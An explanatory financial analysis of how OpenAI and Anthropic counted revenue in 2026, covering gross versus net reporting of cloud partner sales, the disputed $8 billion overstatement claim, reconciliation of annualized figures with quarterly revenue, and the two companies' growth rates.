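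Even the last column is not profit. Anthropic has to pay for computing out of its $84, while Microsoft ran the Azure OpenAI service and presumably paid for the computing out of its $80. If the computing cost $40 in both cases (an invented figure), Anthropic would be left with $44 and OpenAI would still have its $20.

Anthropic records partners' fees as an operating expense, in a category for sales, marketing and partners. This affects its gross margin, a measure investors often use to judge software companies. Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, which normally exclude sales and marketing. With the same invented $40 computing cost, the Claude sale has a gross margin of 60% under Anthropic's method. It would be 52% if Anthropic reported net, and 44% if Anthropic reported gross but treated Amazon's fee as a direct cost. Anthropic's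 method therefore produces both the largest revenue and the highest gross margin of the three. This is a reasonable way to classify a distribution fee, but comparing Anthropic's gross margin with another company's requires knowing where that company records its own partner fees.

Reporting Azure sales gross would have raised OpenAI's revenue figure, because each dollar it recorded from Azure represented five dollars of customer spending. If $1 billion of the $25 billion had come from Microsoft's payments, for example, the gross figure would have been $29 billion. The $70 billion figure from September came from this kind of calculation.

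### OpenAI's payments to Microsoft

Under its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of the revenue from its own sales, including ChatGPT subscriptions. Microsoft paid OpenAI the same percentage on Azure sales, so the two payments are easy to confuse, but they affect OpenAI's revenue differently.

| | Azure sales | OpenAI's own sales |
|---|---|---|
| Who sells to the customer | Microsoft | OpenAI |
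| Who pays the 20% | Microsoft pays OpenAI | OpenAI pays Microsoft |
| OpenAI's revenue from a $100 sale | $20 | $100 |
| OpenAI's expense for the revenue share | None | $20 |
| Left for OpenAI | $20 | $80, before computing costs |

OpenAI counts its payments to Microsoft as costs and does not subtract them from revenue. Its audited accounts for 2025 list them below the $13.07 billion of revenue, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI reports the full amount because it is clearly the principal under the test. It runs ChatGPT, sets its price and answers to its subscribers, and promising Microsoft a fifth of the proceeds doesn't change that.

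OpenAI reports its own sales gross, as Anthropic does, so the common summary that "Anthropic reports gross and OpenAI reports net" is wrong about most of OpenAI's business. The Information reported in May, from newly available data, that businesses bought more access to OpenAI's models from OpenAI than from Microsoft over the three years of exclusivity. The $25 billion is OpenAI's revenue before Microsoft's share is deducted. If the 20% applied to all of it, OpenAI owed Microsoft about $5 billion a year at the February pace.

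Because of the difference between the two columns, OpenAI's revenue could also grow without customers spending more. If a business moved $100 of monthly spending from Azure to OpenAI's own API, OpenAI's monthly revenue from that business would rise from $20 to $100. OpenAI would then have to pay for the computing and give Microsoft $20, so its profit would rise by far less than its revenue, if at all. Some of the growth in early 2026 may have come from customers who switched, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to tell how much.

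### The April 2026 agreement

In late April 2026, about two months after the period the $25 billion figure covers, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a revised agreement. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its sales. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, with the total now capped. Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's technology through 2032, but the license was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider.

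| OpenAI's revenue from a $100 sale | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Through Azure | $20 | None |
| Directly from OpenAI | $100 | $100 |

If the $25 billion February figure included Microsoft's payments, the end of those payments makes OpenAI's later growth look slower than it was. Suppose again that $1 billion of the February figure came from Microsoft, and that OpenAI's annualized revenue later reached $30 billion. Reported growth would be 20%, but the rest of the business would have grown by 25%, from $24 billion to $30 billion. If OpenAI was already leaving Microsoft's payments out of its annualized figures, as it did in June 2025, the comparison isn't distorted.

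The cap on OpenAI's payments does not affect its revenue, because those payments were always an expense. The cap will help OpenAI's profits if sales grow enough to reach it before 2030. OpenAI would then keep the part of a $100 direct sale that it used to pay out, and would still report $100 of revenue.

The revision gave OpenAI a stronger reason to prefer almost any other sales channel to Azure. A sale through Azure used to bring OpenAI $20 with no computing costs. It now brings in nothing directly, though OpenAI may still benefit from paying Microsoft less in total over the life of the agreement.

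In early September, Axios, citing The Information, still said OpenAI recorded only its share of certain sales through partners "like Microsoft". But under the announced terms, OpenAI by then had no share of new Azure sales. The description may refer to the earlier arrangement, or to a kind of sale that the revised terms treat differently.

### Sales through Amazon

After the exclusivity ended, OpenAI also began selling its models through Amazon. It has not said publicly how it counts these sales, and its practice with Microsoft is a poor guide because the accounting depends on the terms of each arrangement. If OpenAI sets the price on Amazon's platform and is responsible for the service, as Anthropic says it is for Claude, it should report the full amount customers pay. If Amazon sells the models as its own service and pays OpenAI a percentage of the sales, OpenAI should report only what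 Amazon pays it.

On a $100 sale with a 16% fee, OpenAI would record $100 as the principal or $84 as an agent. On terms like those it once had with Microsoft, it would record $20. September's grossed-up figure suggests that OpenAI was still reporting at least some partner sales net at that point, since otherwise there would have been nothing to add back, but the figure doesn't show which partner was involved.

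These accounting choices don't affect the $25 billion, because in February OpenAI's models were sold only through Microsoft and OpenAI, but they do affect figures from later in the year. If OpenAI reports its Amazon sales gross, then when a customer moves $100 of spending from Azure to Amazon, OpenAI's reported revenue from that spending rises from zero to $100.

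## The dispute over whether Anthropic's figure is inflated

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in a memo that Anthropic was using an "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is". She estimated that it inflated Anthropic's annualized revenue, which had just passed $30 billion, by about $8 billion. The memo was four pages long, according to crypto.news' *openai internal memo attacks anthropic*, and reached the press within days.

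Taking $8 billion off Anthropic's figure leaves $22 billion. OpenAI's reported pace was around $24 billion, so the correction happened to put Anthropic behind, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo* pointed out. Written out as steps, the argument is:

1. Anthropic counts the full price of the Claude sales it makes through Amazon and Google, including the part those companies keep.
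2. It ought to count only the part it keeps itself.
3. Doing so would remove about $8 billion.
4. Anthropic's annualized revenue is therefore about $22 billion, which is less than OpenAI's.

Dresser described Anthropic's method correctly, and Anthropic kept the same method in its S-1. Her estimate of $8 billion is much harder to defend.

### How much the partners keep

Switching from gross to net reporting removes only the partners' cut of sales from revenue, so an overstatement of $8 billion requires either very large partner sales or a very large cut.

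| Partners' average cut | Partner sales needed to reach $8 billion | Share of Anthropic's $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | $50 billion | 167% |
| 30% | $26.7 billion | 89% |
| 50% | $16 billion | 53% |
| 57% | $14 billion | 47% |
| 80% | $10 billion | 33% |

According to Anthropic's prospectus, which came out months after the memo, cloud partners handled 47% of the company's sales in 2025. If that share held in April 2026, partner sales made up about $14.1 billion of the $30 billion. For Dresser's number to be right, the partners would have had to keep 57% of that money, far more than the roughly 16% Reuters calculated they kept in 2025.

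At 16%, the partners' cut is $2.3 billion, and Anthropic's net figure is $27.7 billion. On these assumptions, Dresser's estimate is about three and a half times too high. The 16% is an average for the previous year, and Anthropic may have agreed to different terms since. But even if the average cut had doubled to 32%, net reporting would have removed only $4.5 billion.

Dresser may have had more in mind than partner sales. Gizmodo describes the "grossing up" of revenue-sharing agreements as one of her objections, but it does not report any others or explain how she arrived at $8 billion. She also had no access to Anthropic's contracts. OpenAI may have assumed that Anthropic's terms resembled its own. OpenAI received only 20% of what customers spent on its models through Microsoft's Azure, and if Anthropic had also received 20%, partner sales of $10 billion would have produced an $8 billion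 overstatement. That $10 billion would be a third of Anthropic's revenue, close to the 32% that came through cloud providers in 2024. This is a guess, but it shows how an OpenAI executive could have reached the number in good faith.

### Semafor's $8 billion

On 10 April, Albergotti (2026) reported a different $8 billion figure in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, an article for the news site Semafor. This was the upper estimate of the difference in annualized revenue between the two accounting methods. A person familiar with the numbers based it on how much OpenAI would add to its own figure if it counted partner sales gross.

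OpenAI recorded 20 cents of each dollar that customers spent through a cloud partner, so counting the revenue gross adds the other 80 cents. If that 80% comes to $8 billion, customers spent $10 billion a year and OpenAI recorded $2 billion. Microsoft was the only such partner at the time, so the $10 billion would all have been Azure sales.

| | Dresser's $8 billion | Semafor's $8 billion |
|---|---|---|
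| Whose revenue it adjusts | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
| Direction | Subtracts the partners' cut | Adds Microsoft's cut |
| Effect | $30 billion becomes $22 billion | $24 billion becomes $32 billion |
| Who supplied it | An OpenAI executive | One unnamed person |

Either adjustment puts the two companies on the same basis if the number behind it is right. Dresser's makes both figures net, and Semafor's makes both gross. Applying both adjustments would give $22 billion for Anthropic and $32 billion for OpenAI, a gap of $10 billion, but Anthropic's figure would then be net and OpenAI's gross, the reverse of how the companies report them.

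There is also no reason for the two amounts to match, because one depends on what Amazon and Google keep from Claude sales and the other on what Microsoft kept from sales of OpenAI's models, under quite different contracts. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have taken the amount OpenAI would gain from gross reporting and subtracted it from Anthropic's revenue.

Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, an article about the memo, mistakenly states that Anthropic had reached "a reported $8 billion in ARR". The reported figure was $30 billion, and the $8 billion was probably the amount of the alleged overstatement.

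Semafor's number is more plausible because the 80% cut it is based on matches what other outlets reported about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. But it is a ceiling ("up to $8 billion") from one person, and it implies $10 billion of Azure sales, which looks high. Businesses bought more from OpenAI than from Microsoft over the three years in which Microsoft was the only other seller. If that was still true in early 2026, OpenAI's direct sales to businesses would have exceeded $10 billion, or 40% of its $25 billion. That is possible, but it suggests the true amount was somewhat below $8 billion.

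Albergotti's sources said that OpenAI counted its 20-cent share as revenue, so the $25 billion may have included Microsoft's payments. If OpenAI did this in February, up to $2 billion of the $25 billion came from Microsoft, and customers were spending up to $33 billion a year on OpenAI's models through OpenAI and Microsoft combined.

### Whether gross reporting is inflation

In June, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors as well as employees that Anthropic's accounting method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting standards and reports revenue gross because it is the principal in these sales.

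Outside experts mostly agree with Anthropic that its method is allowed. Mills reported that both companies comply with GAAP and, drawing on the accounting professor Francine McKenna, that their methods differ because they see their roles in partner sales differently. The technology analyst Evans (2026) cautioned that Anthropic reports revenue before subtracting payments to partners, while OpenAI reports it after, but he dismissed the idea that Anthropic's revenue was made up, since that would be securities fraud.

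The harshest outside criticism came from Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, who told Morningstar that OpenAI and Anthropic were in an "accounting arms race" and that neither was "reporting on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit", meaning one by any of the four largest accounting firms. Rolfes was right about annualized revenue in one sense, because no accounting standard defines it. But his prediction has not held up for Anthropic's partner sales, which the company also reports gross in its S-1. Futurum Group had expected regulators to look closely at this choice, and thought the outcome would determine whether Anthropic's public accounts resembled its announced run rates, which they do in the version it filed publicly.

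Dresser also claimed that OpenAI's metrics were closer to what it "would be held to as a public company". Public companies must use the accounting method that fits their contracts, and a principal must report gross revenue. OpenAI reports gross revenue when it is the principal and does not subtract the 20% of its sales that it pays Microsoft, just as Anthropic does not subtract Amazon's fees.

Dresser's comparison removed only Anthropic's payments to its partners. The two companies' payments differ, since Amazon helps to sell Claude and Microsoft's share comes from a broader agreement with OpenAI. But if the aim is to remove money that a company collects and then passes to a partner, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft should be removed too. If $2 billion of OpenAI's $24 billion came from Microsoft, about $22 billion came from OpenAI's own sales. Subtracting Microsoft's 20% share of those sales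 leaves OpenAI with $19.6 billion in total, compared with $27.7 billion for Anthropic.

Anthropic's figure can fairly be called inflated only in the narrow sense that it is higher than it would be under net reporting, probably by about 8%. Comparing it with OpenAI's without adjusting either figure is therefore misleading. The evidence does not indicate an $8 billion overstatement or any breach of accounting rules.

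### $70 billion and $50 billion

In the autumn, a revenue figure for OpenAI had been adjusted in the opposite direction. On 29 September 2026, Mills reported on Axios that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown more than 70% since the start of July, to almost $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that the figure was almost $50 billion. Mills and Reuters both attributed most or all of the gap to an attempt to count partner sales the way Anthropic does.

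In *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI's own investors’*, Dina (2026) describes how news outlets disagreed about the source of the $70 billion figure. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. The Financial Times blamed OpenAI's investors, and a source told CNN that the number had not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one unnamed investor, who made an estimate after Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said that annualized revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

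If Reuters is right, OpenAI was showing investors a grossed-up figure less than six months after Dresser criticized Anthropic for grossing up. The other accounts imply that the figure was an outsider's estimate that reporters mistook for OpenAI's own. More outlets attribute the figure to investors, but they all relied on anonymous sources, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation. The Information also reported that OpenAI had not disputed the earlier figures.

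Friar's 70% growth figure implies that OpenAI started from about $29 billion at the end of June if it reached $50 billion, or from about $41 billion if it reached $70 billion. Evans had written around the end of May that OpenAI had apparently just passed $30 billion, which fits the $50 billion total much better.

Counting partner sales gross could account for the missing $20 billion, but only if customers were spending about that much a year on OpenAI's models through cloud partners. OpenAI had received no share of Azure sales since April, so counting them gross would add everything customers paid. According to KSL, OpenAI also leaves out sales through other cloud partners, such as Amazon. Spending of $20 billion would be twice the maximum implied by Semafor's report in April, but OpenAI's revenue from businesses had more than doubled since July, so sales through the clouds might have doubled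 too.

The figure of "almost $70 billion" could also have come from a simpler mistake, applying Friar's growth rate to OpenAI's August revenue. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $40 billion in mid-August, and multiplying $40 billion by 1.7 gives $68 billion. An investor who did this would have counted half the summer's growth twice. No source has described such an error, but it would fit The Information's account of one investor's estimate. If it happened, the $70 billion was not a sound gross figure either.

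A person with knowledge of OpenAI's August figure of "more than $40 billion" later told The Information that it included the revenue OpenAI used to receive from Azure sales. Those payments had stopped around April. If OpenAI's annualized revenue grew steadily from $29 billion in June to $50 billion in September, it would have been about $38 billion in mid-August. Adding the $2 billion a year that Azure may have brought in gives $40 billion, though the match may be a coincidence. OpenAI did not calculate the August figure and September's "almost $50 billion" in the same way, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth.

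On 9 October, a day after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its annualized revenue to reach or exceed $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI had given investors this forecast during talks about a funding round. The forecast was for December and presumably used OpenAI's usual method, while the earlier $70 billion figure, for September, was supposed to describe sales already being made. OpenAI had not yet reached $70 billion. Getting there from $50 billion at the end of September would require growth of 40% by the end of December, or about 12% a month.

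### Putting two figures on the same basis

Converting between the two methods takes one formula:

gross figure = net figure + (partner sales × partner's cut)

"Partner sales" here means what customers paid, and the cut is the percentage that the partner keeps. The work lies in finding the inputs, and the order matters:

1. Find the date of each figure. At companies growing this fast, a gap of one month can matter as much as the accounting.
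2. Find out what each figure includes. A company may count partner sales gross, count them net or leave them out.
3. Find each company's partner sales. If only its own share is known, divide that amount by the percentage it receives. OpenAI's $2 billion from Azure, divided by 20%, gives $10 billion.
4. Multiply each partner's sales by that partner's cut, since contracts differ.
5. Add the result to a net figure to make it gross, or subtract it from a gross figure to make it net. Adjust only one of the two companies.

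If a company has left out partner sales entirely, adding customers' full payments for those sales gives its gross revenue, and adding only its own share of them gives its net revenue.

The table uses the numbers available for April 2026 to show each company on both bases. A comparison should use only one of the last two rows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reported figure | $30 billion, gross | $24 billion, net |
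| Partner sales | $14.1 billion | Up to $10 billion |
| Partners' cut | 16%, or $2.3 billion | 80%, or up to $8 billion |
| Gross figure | $30 billion | Up to $32 billion |
| Net figure | $27.7 billion | $24 billion |

Which company had more revenue depends on whether it is measured before or after partners take their cut. OpenAI may have been ahead on gross revenue, the amount customers spent on its models, while Anthropic was ahead on net revenue, the amount it received, because Microsoft took a far larger cut of OpenAI's partner sales than Amazon and Google took of Anthropic's. Albergotti's conclusion that Anthropic had not quite overtaken OpenAI holds for gross revenue. Dresser based her argument on net revenue, where these numbers favor Anthropic.

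Neither company's lead is certain. OpenAI's gross lead disappears if Azure sales were below $7.5 billion, and Anthropic's net lead disappears if its partners kept more than about 43%. The dates of the revenue figures don't match well either. The $24 billion looks like OpenAI's rounded figure of $2 billion a month multiplied by 12, and it is lower than the figure for February, which was more than $25 billion. If OpenAI grew steadily from $25 billion at the end of February to $30 billion at the end of May, it was at about $27 billion when Anthropic announced $30 billion, and the two were almost level on the net basis. Dresser could therefore have been nearly right about the ranking even though her $8 billion figure was far too high.

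Anthropic's S-1 now provides most of the data needed to apply the formula to Anthropic, although a current percentage for each partner would be better than a 2025 average. Much less data is available for OpenAI. Any estimate for the period before May 2026 depends on a single upper limit for Azure sales from an anonymous source. For later months, OpenAI's own accounts may not be enough even after it publishes them, because it no longer receives any revenue from Azure sales. Microsoft knows how much its customers spend on OpenAI's models, and without that number nobody outside the two companies can calculate a reliable gross figure for OpenAI.

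## How the $25 billion compares with OpenAI's later revenue

OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion, an average of $1.9 billion a month. If OpenAI annualizes by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, the leaked $25 billion means it took in $1.92 billion in February, which is easy to believe. The annual pace is harder to reconcile with the quarter's revenue, because a steady $25 billion a year would have produced about $6.2 billion in three months.

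The $5.7 billion figure is better supported than the February leak. The Information reported it on 21 May, citing two people with knowledge of the finances, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter*. The Information later reported the same figure, citing documents OpenAI had shared with shareholders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*.

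The headline of The Information's May story, *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*, rounds up the $5.7 billion and is not a separate, higher estimate. OpenAI later told investors that second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, up 18%, which is consistent with $5.7 billion in the first quarter. Growth from $5.9 billion would have been 14%.

### "$2B in revenue per month"

On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) announced a funding round and wrote that it was "now generating $2B in revenue per month". The first quarter's monthly average was $1.9 billion, which rounds to $2 billion. OpenAI rounded more loosely elsewhere in the announcement, where it gave its revenue as "$1B per quarter" by the end of 2024. Its annualized revenue that December was about $5.5 billion, or nearly $1.4 billion a quarter.

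The $24 billion pace that appeared in April, often alongside Denise Dresser's memo, is OpenAI's rounded $2 billion a month multiplied by 12, so it does not show that revenue fell from February's $25 billion pace. Martin Peers of The Information did that multiplication a week after the announcement, and Gizmodo calls the result a "reported run rate" without attributing it to the memo.

### Checking February against the quarter

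Subtracting February's revenue from the quarter's leaves the revenue for January and March, which total 62 days. Scaling that amount to 365 days gives an annualized figure to compare with the $25 billion. The table also shows the results for $5.9 billion, in case "nearly $6 billion" was more accurate, and for a multiplier of 12.

| First-quarter revenue | Multiplier | February | January and March together | Annual pace in January and March |
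|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.7 billion | 13 | $1.92 billion | $3.78 billion | $22.2 billion |
| $5.9 billion | 13 | $1.92 billion | $3.98 billion | $23.4 billion |
| $5.7 billion | 12 | $2.08 billion | $3.62 billion | $21.3 billion |

When a company grows steadily, its January revenue is below February's by about as much as its March revenue is above it, so January and March should average about the same as February. On the best figures, OpenAI's average for those two months was 11% below February's pace.

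If March matched February's annualized pace of $25 billion, it brought in $2.12 billion. That would leave $1.65 billion of first-quarter revenue for January, an annualized pace of $19.5 billion. OpenAI's pace would then have fallen from $21.4 billion in December before growing 28% in February. If January instead matched December, March's pace was about $23 billion, down from February. Neither pattern looks much like the steady 8% monthly growth that the March story implied.

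The mismatch is larger if OpenAI multiplies by 12. January and March would then have averaged $1.81 billion, 13% less than February, even though both are three days longer. This is another reason to think OpenAI multiplies by 13.

### Why the quarter fell short of the February pace

Rounding is too small to explain the difference. Even if the $5.7 billion were as much as $5.75 billion, the pace for January and March would rise only to $22.5 billion. The February figure had "topped" $25 billion, so if it was rounded, the actual gap is probably slightly larger.

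The unusually strong week that GMT8 Press reported fits the numbers much better. With an ordinary week instead, the February figure would have been about $23.3 billion, close to OpenAI's average pace of $23.1 billion over the whole quarter. Usage may have peaked in February too. ChatGPT had about 920 million weekly users that month and averaged 905 million over the quarter, according to PYMNTS. But most users pay nothing, so user numbers are a loose guide to sales.

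The length of February may also have raised the figure, because multiplying by 13 counts 13 payments a year from each monthly subscriber instead of 12. OpenAI said in March that business customers provided more than 40% of revenue, which leaves up to 60% from consumers, most of it presumably from monthly subscriptions. If 60% of the $25 billion came from such subscriptions, counting 12 payments would reduce the total to about $23.8 billion. This applies only if OpenAI counted payments as they came in, rather than spreading each subscription evenly over the days it covered.

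The annualized figure may also include money that OpenAI had not yet recognized as revenue. If a company paid $12 million in February for a year of ChatGPT seats, OpenAI would recognize $1 million of it each month. Counting the whole payment in the four-week total and multiplying by 13 would add $156 million to annualized revenue. There is no report that OpenAI does this, and Sri Muppidi described the company as annualizing revenue, not payments. But OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

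Monthly accounts for the first quarter would settle most of this. Without them, we can partly test the explanations against later quarters. A strong week or a short month in February can distort only the February figure, but if OpenAI counts different things in its recorded and annualized revenue, the recorded revenue should stay below the annualized figures all year.

### The missed targets

On 27 April, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground with programmers and businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI was still struggling with subscribers who cancel. OpenAI had also missed its target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025.

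Other outlets repeated the story with small changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* says OpenAI missed a first-quarter target, while Bloomberg and Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*, refer to monthly targets. These claims differ even though they come from a single original report, but a company that misses several monthly targets will usually miss its quarterly target too.

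The Journal also reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told other leaders she was worried about paying for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* quotes Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "ridiculous" and saying they were "totally aligned" on buying computing capacity. In the quoted remarks, they deny disagreeing about spending but do not address the reported missed sales targets.

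The missed targets don't contradict the $25 billion. Nobody has published the targets, and OpenAI may have been aiming for more than $25 billion in February. The misses do make a weak January or March more plausible, as the first-quarter arithmetic requires. The Information judged that OpenAI was still on pace after the first quarter for its goal of $30 billion in 2026, which would require an average of $8.1 billion in each remaining quarter.

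### A slow spring and a fast summer

OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $30 billion by late May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. Friar's figure of 70% growth for the third quarter implies about $29 billion at the end of June. Either sales were flat in June or the May figure was rounded up.

Second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion is consistent with the February leak, as it is 7% more than the $6.25 billion that a steady $25 billion annual pace would have produced. Some shareholders were still disappointed because they had hoped OpenAI would do more to catch up with Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第二季度营收67亿美元 增速18%远不及对手Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

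The 18% growth from the previous quarter works out to between 5% and 6% a month, which is slower than the 17% growth in the March headline, or about 8% a month over January and February. Projecting the February growth rate through the spring would therefore have overestimated revenue.

Growth then picked up sharply. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that annualized revenue had risen more than 20% in July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Friar told a staff meeting that July had added more annualized revenue than the whole second quarter, according to 赵's *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话*, which draws on a partial transcript that CNBC obtained. The two statements are consistent, since a 20% rise from $29 billion is nearly $6 billion, while OpenAI had added only about $4 billion between February and June.

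On 13 August, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, citing unnamed people. The company declined to comment. That total still included the discontinued payments from Microsoft.

Revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the number to a person familiar with what OpenAI told investors, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites The Wall Street Journal for the same amount. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before reached $10 billion in a quarter and that the amount was almost three times its revenue a year earlier. This is consistent with the 2025 monthly figures. If monthly revenue rose in a straight line from $1 billion in July 2025 to $1.78 billion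 that December, revenue for the third quarter of 2025 was about $3.5 billion.

### The autumn plateau

*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) notes that OpenAI's annualized revenue was reported in October as about $50 billion, after an earlier figure of $70 billion that had counted partner sales differently. It was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November. Forlini, citing the Journal, puts that about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations and partly blames the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released that month.

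A 20% shortfall means that OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion by then. This matches its October forecast of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, because steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would reach $62.6 billion at the end of November. To reach the forecast from $50 billion, OpenAI would have to grow 40% in December.

The billing error can't explain the plateau, because the error began on 17 November, more than six weeks after growth stopped.

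OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business" and that its annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. That quarter ended just before the plateau began, so OpenAI's claim and the Journal's report can both be true. The company also pointed to its advertising, which according to Landymore was on track in August to bring in $1 billion a year. That is about 2% of a $50 billion total, so even doubling it would barely change the overall figure.

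| Period or date in 2026 | Figure | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February | More than $25 billion | Annualized revenue | One unnamed person, in The Information |
| 31 March | $2 billion a month | Monthly revenue, rounded | OpenAI |
| April | About $24 billion | The rounded monthly figure times 12 | The Information, Gizmodo |
| January to March | $5.7 billion | Quarterly revenue | The Information, via The Next Web |
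| Late May | Roughly $30 billion | Annualized revenue | The Information, via The Decoder |
| April to June | $6.7 billion | Quarterly revenue | The Wall Street Journal, via 凤凰网 |
| Mid-August | More than $40 billion | Annualized revenue, with former Microsoft income | Bloomberg, via PYMNTS |
| End of September | About $50 billion | Annualized revenue | Landymore |
| July to September | $10 billion | Quarterly revenue | The Information |
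| End of November | About $50 billion | Annualized revenue | The Wall Street Journal, via Forlini |

OpenAI's annualized revenue doubled in the nine months from February to November, growing an average of 8% a month. It had grown at the same rate in January and February, but rarely did afterward. Monthly growth averaged about 4% from February to June and 19% from June to September, and was almost zero from September to November.

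### Annualized figures against recorded revenue

The series is long enough to test whether OpenAI's annualized figures generally imply more revenue than it earns. The simplest assumption for the missing months is that revenue grew at a constant rate between one known figure and the next. The known figures are $21.4 billion for December, $25 billion for February, about $29 billion for June, 20% more than that for July, and $50 billion for September. Dividing each month's annualized figure by 365 and multiplying by the number of days in the month gives that month's expected revenue.

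| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue expected from annualized figures | Revenue reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $6.1 billion | $5.7 billion | 6% lower |
| Second | $7.0 billion | $6.7 billion | 5% lower |
| Third | $10.7 billion | $10 billion | 6% lower |

The close agreement is partly luck, because several of the inputs are rounded. For example, using $49 billion for September instead of $50 billion cuts the third-quarter difference to about 4%. If the February figure was inflated, the estimates for the first and second quarters are too. But a strong week in February can't explain why third-quarter revenue was also below the pace.

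OpenAI's annualized figures therefore probably run a few percent ahead of the revenue it later records. This would happen if OpenAI counts payments it has received but not yet recognized as revenue, or if it counts all subscriptions active on the last day of the period, as Anthropic does. Landymore's December description of the formula mentions "active subscriptions", which could mean subscriptions active on the last day or subscriptions over the whole period. February's strong week may have added to the first-quarter gap, but it is no longer needed to explain it.

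The correction to the original story is small. Taking 6% off $25 billion leaves $23.5 billion, still well above OpenAI's annualized revenue in December. The leaked figure was close to OpenAI's annualized revenue in February, but it was a poor guide to revenue for the whole year. OpenAI took in $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If revenue doesn't grow further this year, the fourth quarter should add about $12 billion, for a total of around $34 billion, above the $30 billion goal OpenAI had when the story appeared.

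## How OpenAI's growth compares with Anthropic's

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $6 billion higher than Anthropic's. By early April Anthropic was ahead, and it has stayed ahead. Most of the figures behind this reversal come from Anthropic, and Willison collected those up to May from the company's announcements. The latest, $81 billion, comes from a November version of its S-1, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the previous version had a blank for 31 October, so the $81 billion is presumably the figure for that date. The $65 billion figure is from Bloomberg, via Axios.

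| Date | Anthropic's annualized revenue | Source | Monthly growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Anthropic | |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic | 37% |
| Around the start of March | More than $19 billion | The Information | 79% |
| 6 April | More than $30 billion | Anthropic | 46% |
| May | More than $47 billion | Anthropic | About 42% |
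| End of July | More than $65 billion | Bloomberg, via Axios | About 14% |
| End of October | $81 billion | Anthropic, via Ehsan | 8% |

The growth rates for May and July are based on the assumption that Anthropic reached $47 billion in mid-May. The 79% rate is the least reliable because it covers only about 16 days.

The Information described Anthropic's $19 billion as 36% higher than two weeks earlier. That implies an earlier figure of about $14 billion, which Anthropic announced on 12 February, so the $19 billion probably dates from the last days of February. It is therefore fair to compare the figure with OpenAI's $25 billion.

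### Monthly growth and the crossing date

The March story reported growth of 17% for OpenAI over two months and 36% for Anthropic over two weeks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. From the end of December to the end of February, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $21.4 billion to $25 billion, or about 8% a month compounded. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $19 billion over the same period, or about 45% a month.

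At the end of February OpenAI's figure was 32% higher than Anthropic's. If both growth rates continued, Anthropic would gain 34% on OpenAI every month (1.453 ÷ 1.081 = 1.344), so it would catch up in slightly less than one. The exact calculation is:

months until crossing = ln(25 ÷ 19) ÷ ln(1.453 ÷ 1.081) = 0.93

That is 28 days, which puts the crossing on 28 March, with both companies at about $27 billion.

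This was a very good forecast. At 45% a month, Anthropic would have reached $29.9 billion on 6 April, the day it announced that it had passed $30 billion. OpenAI was then at $26 billion or $27 billion, judging by its later figures. If both companies grew steadily between their reported figures, Anthropic passed OpenAI around 25 March.

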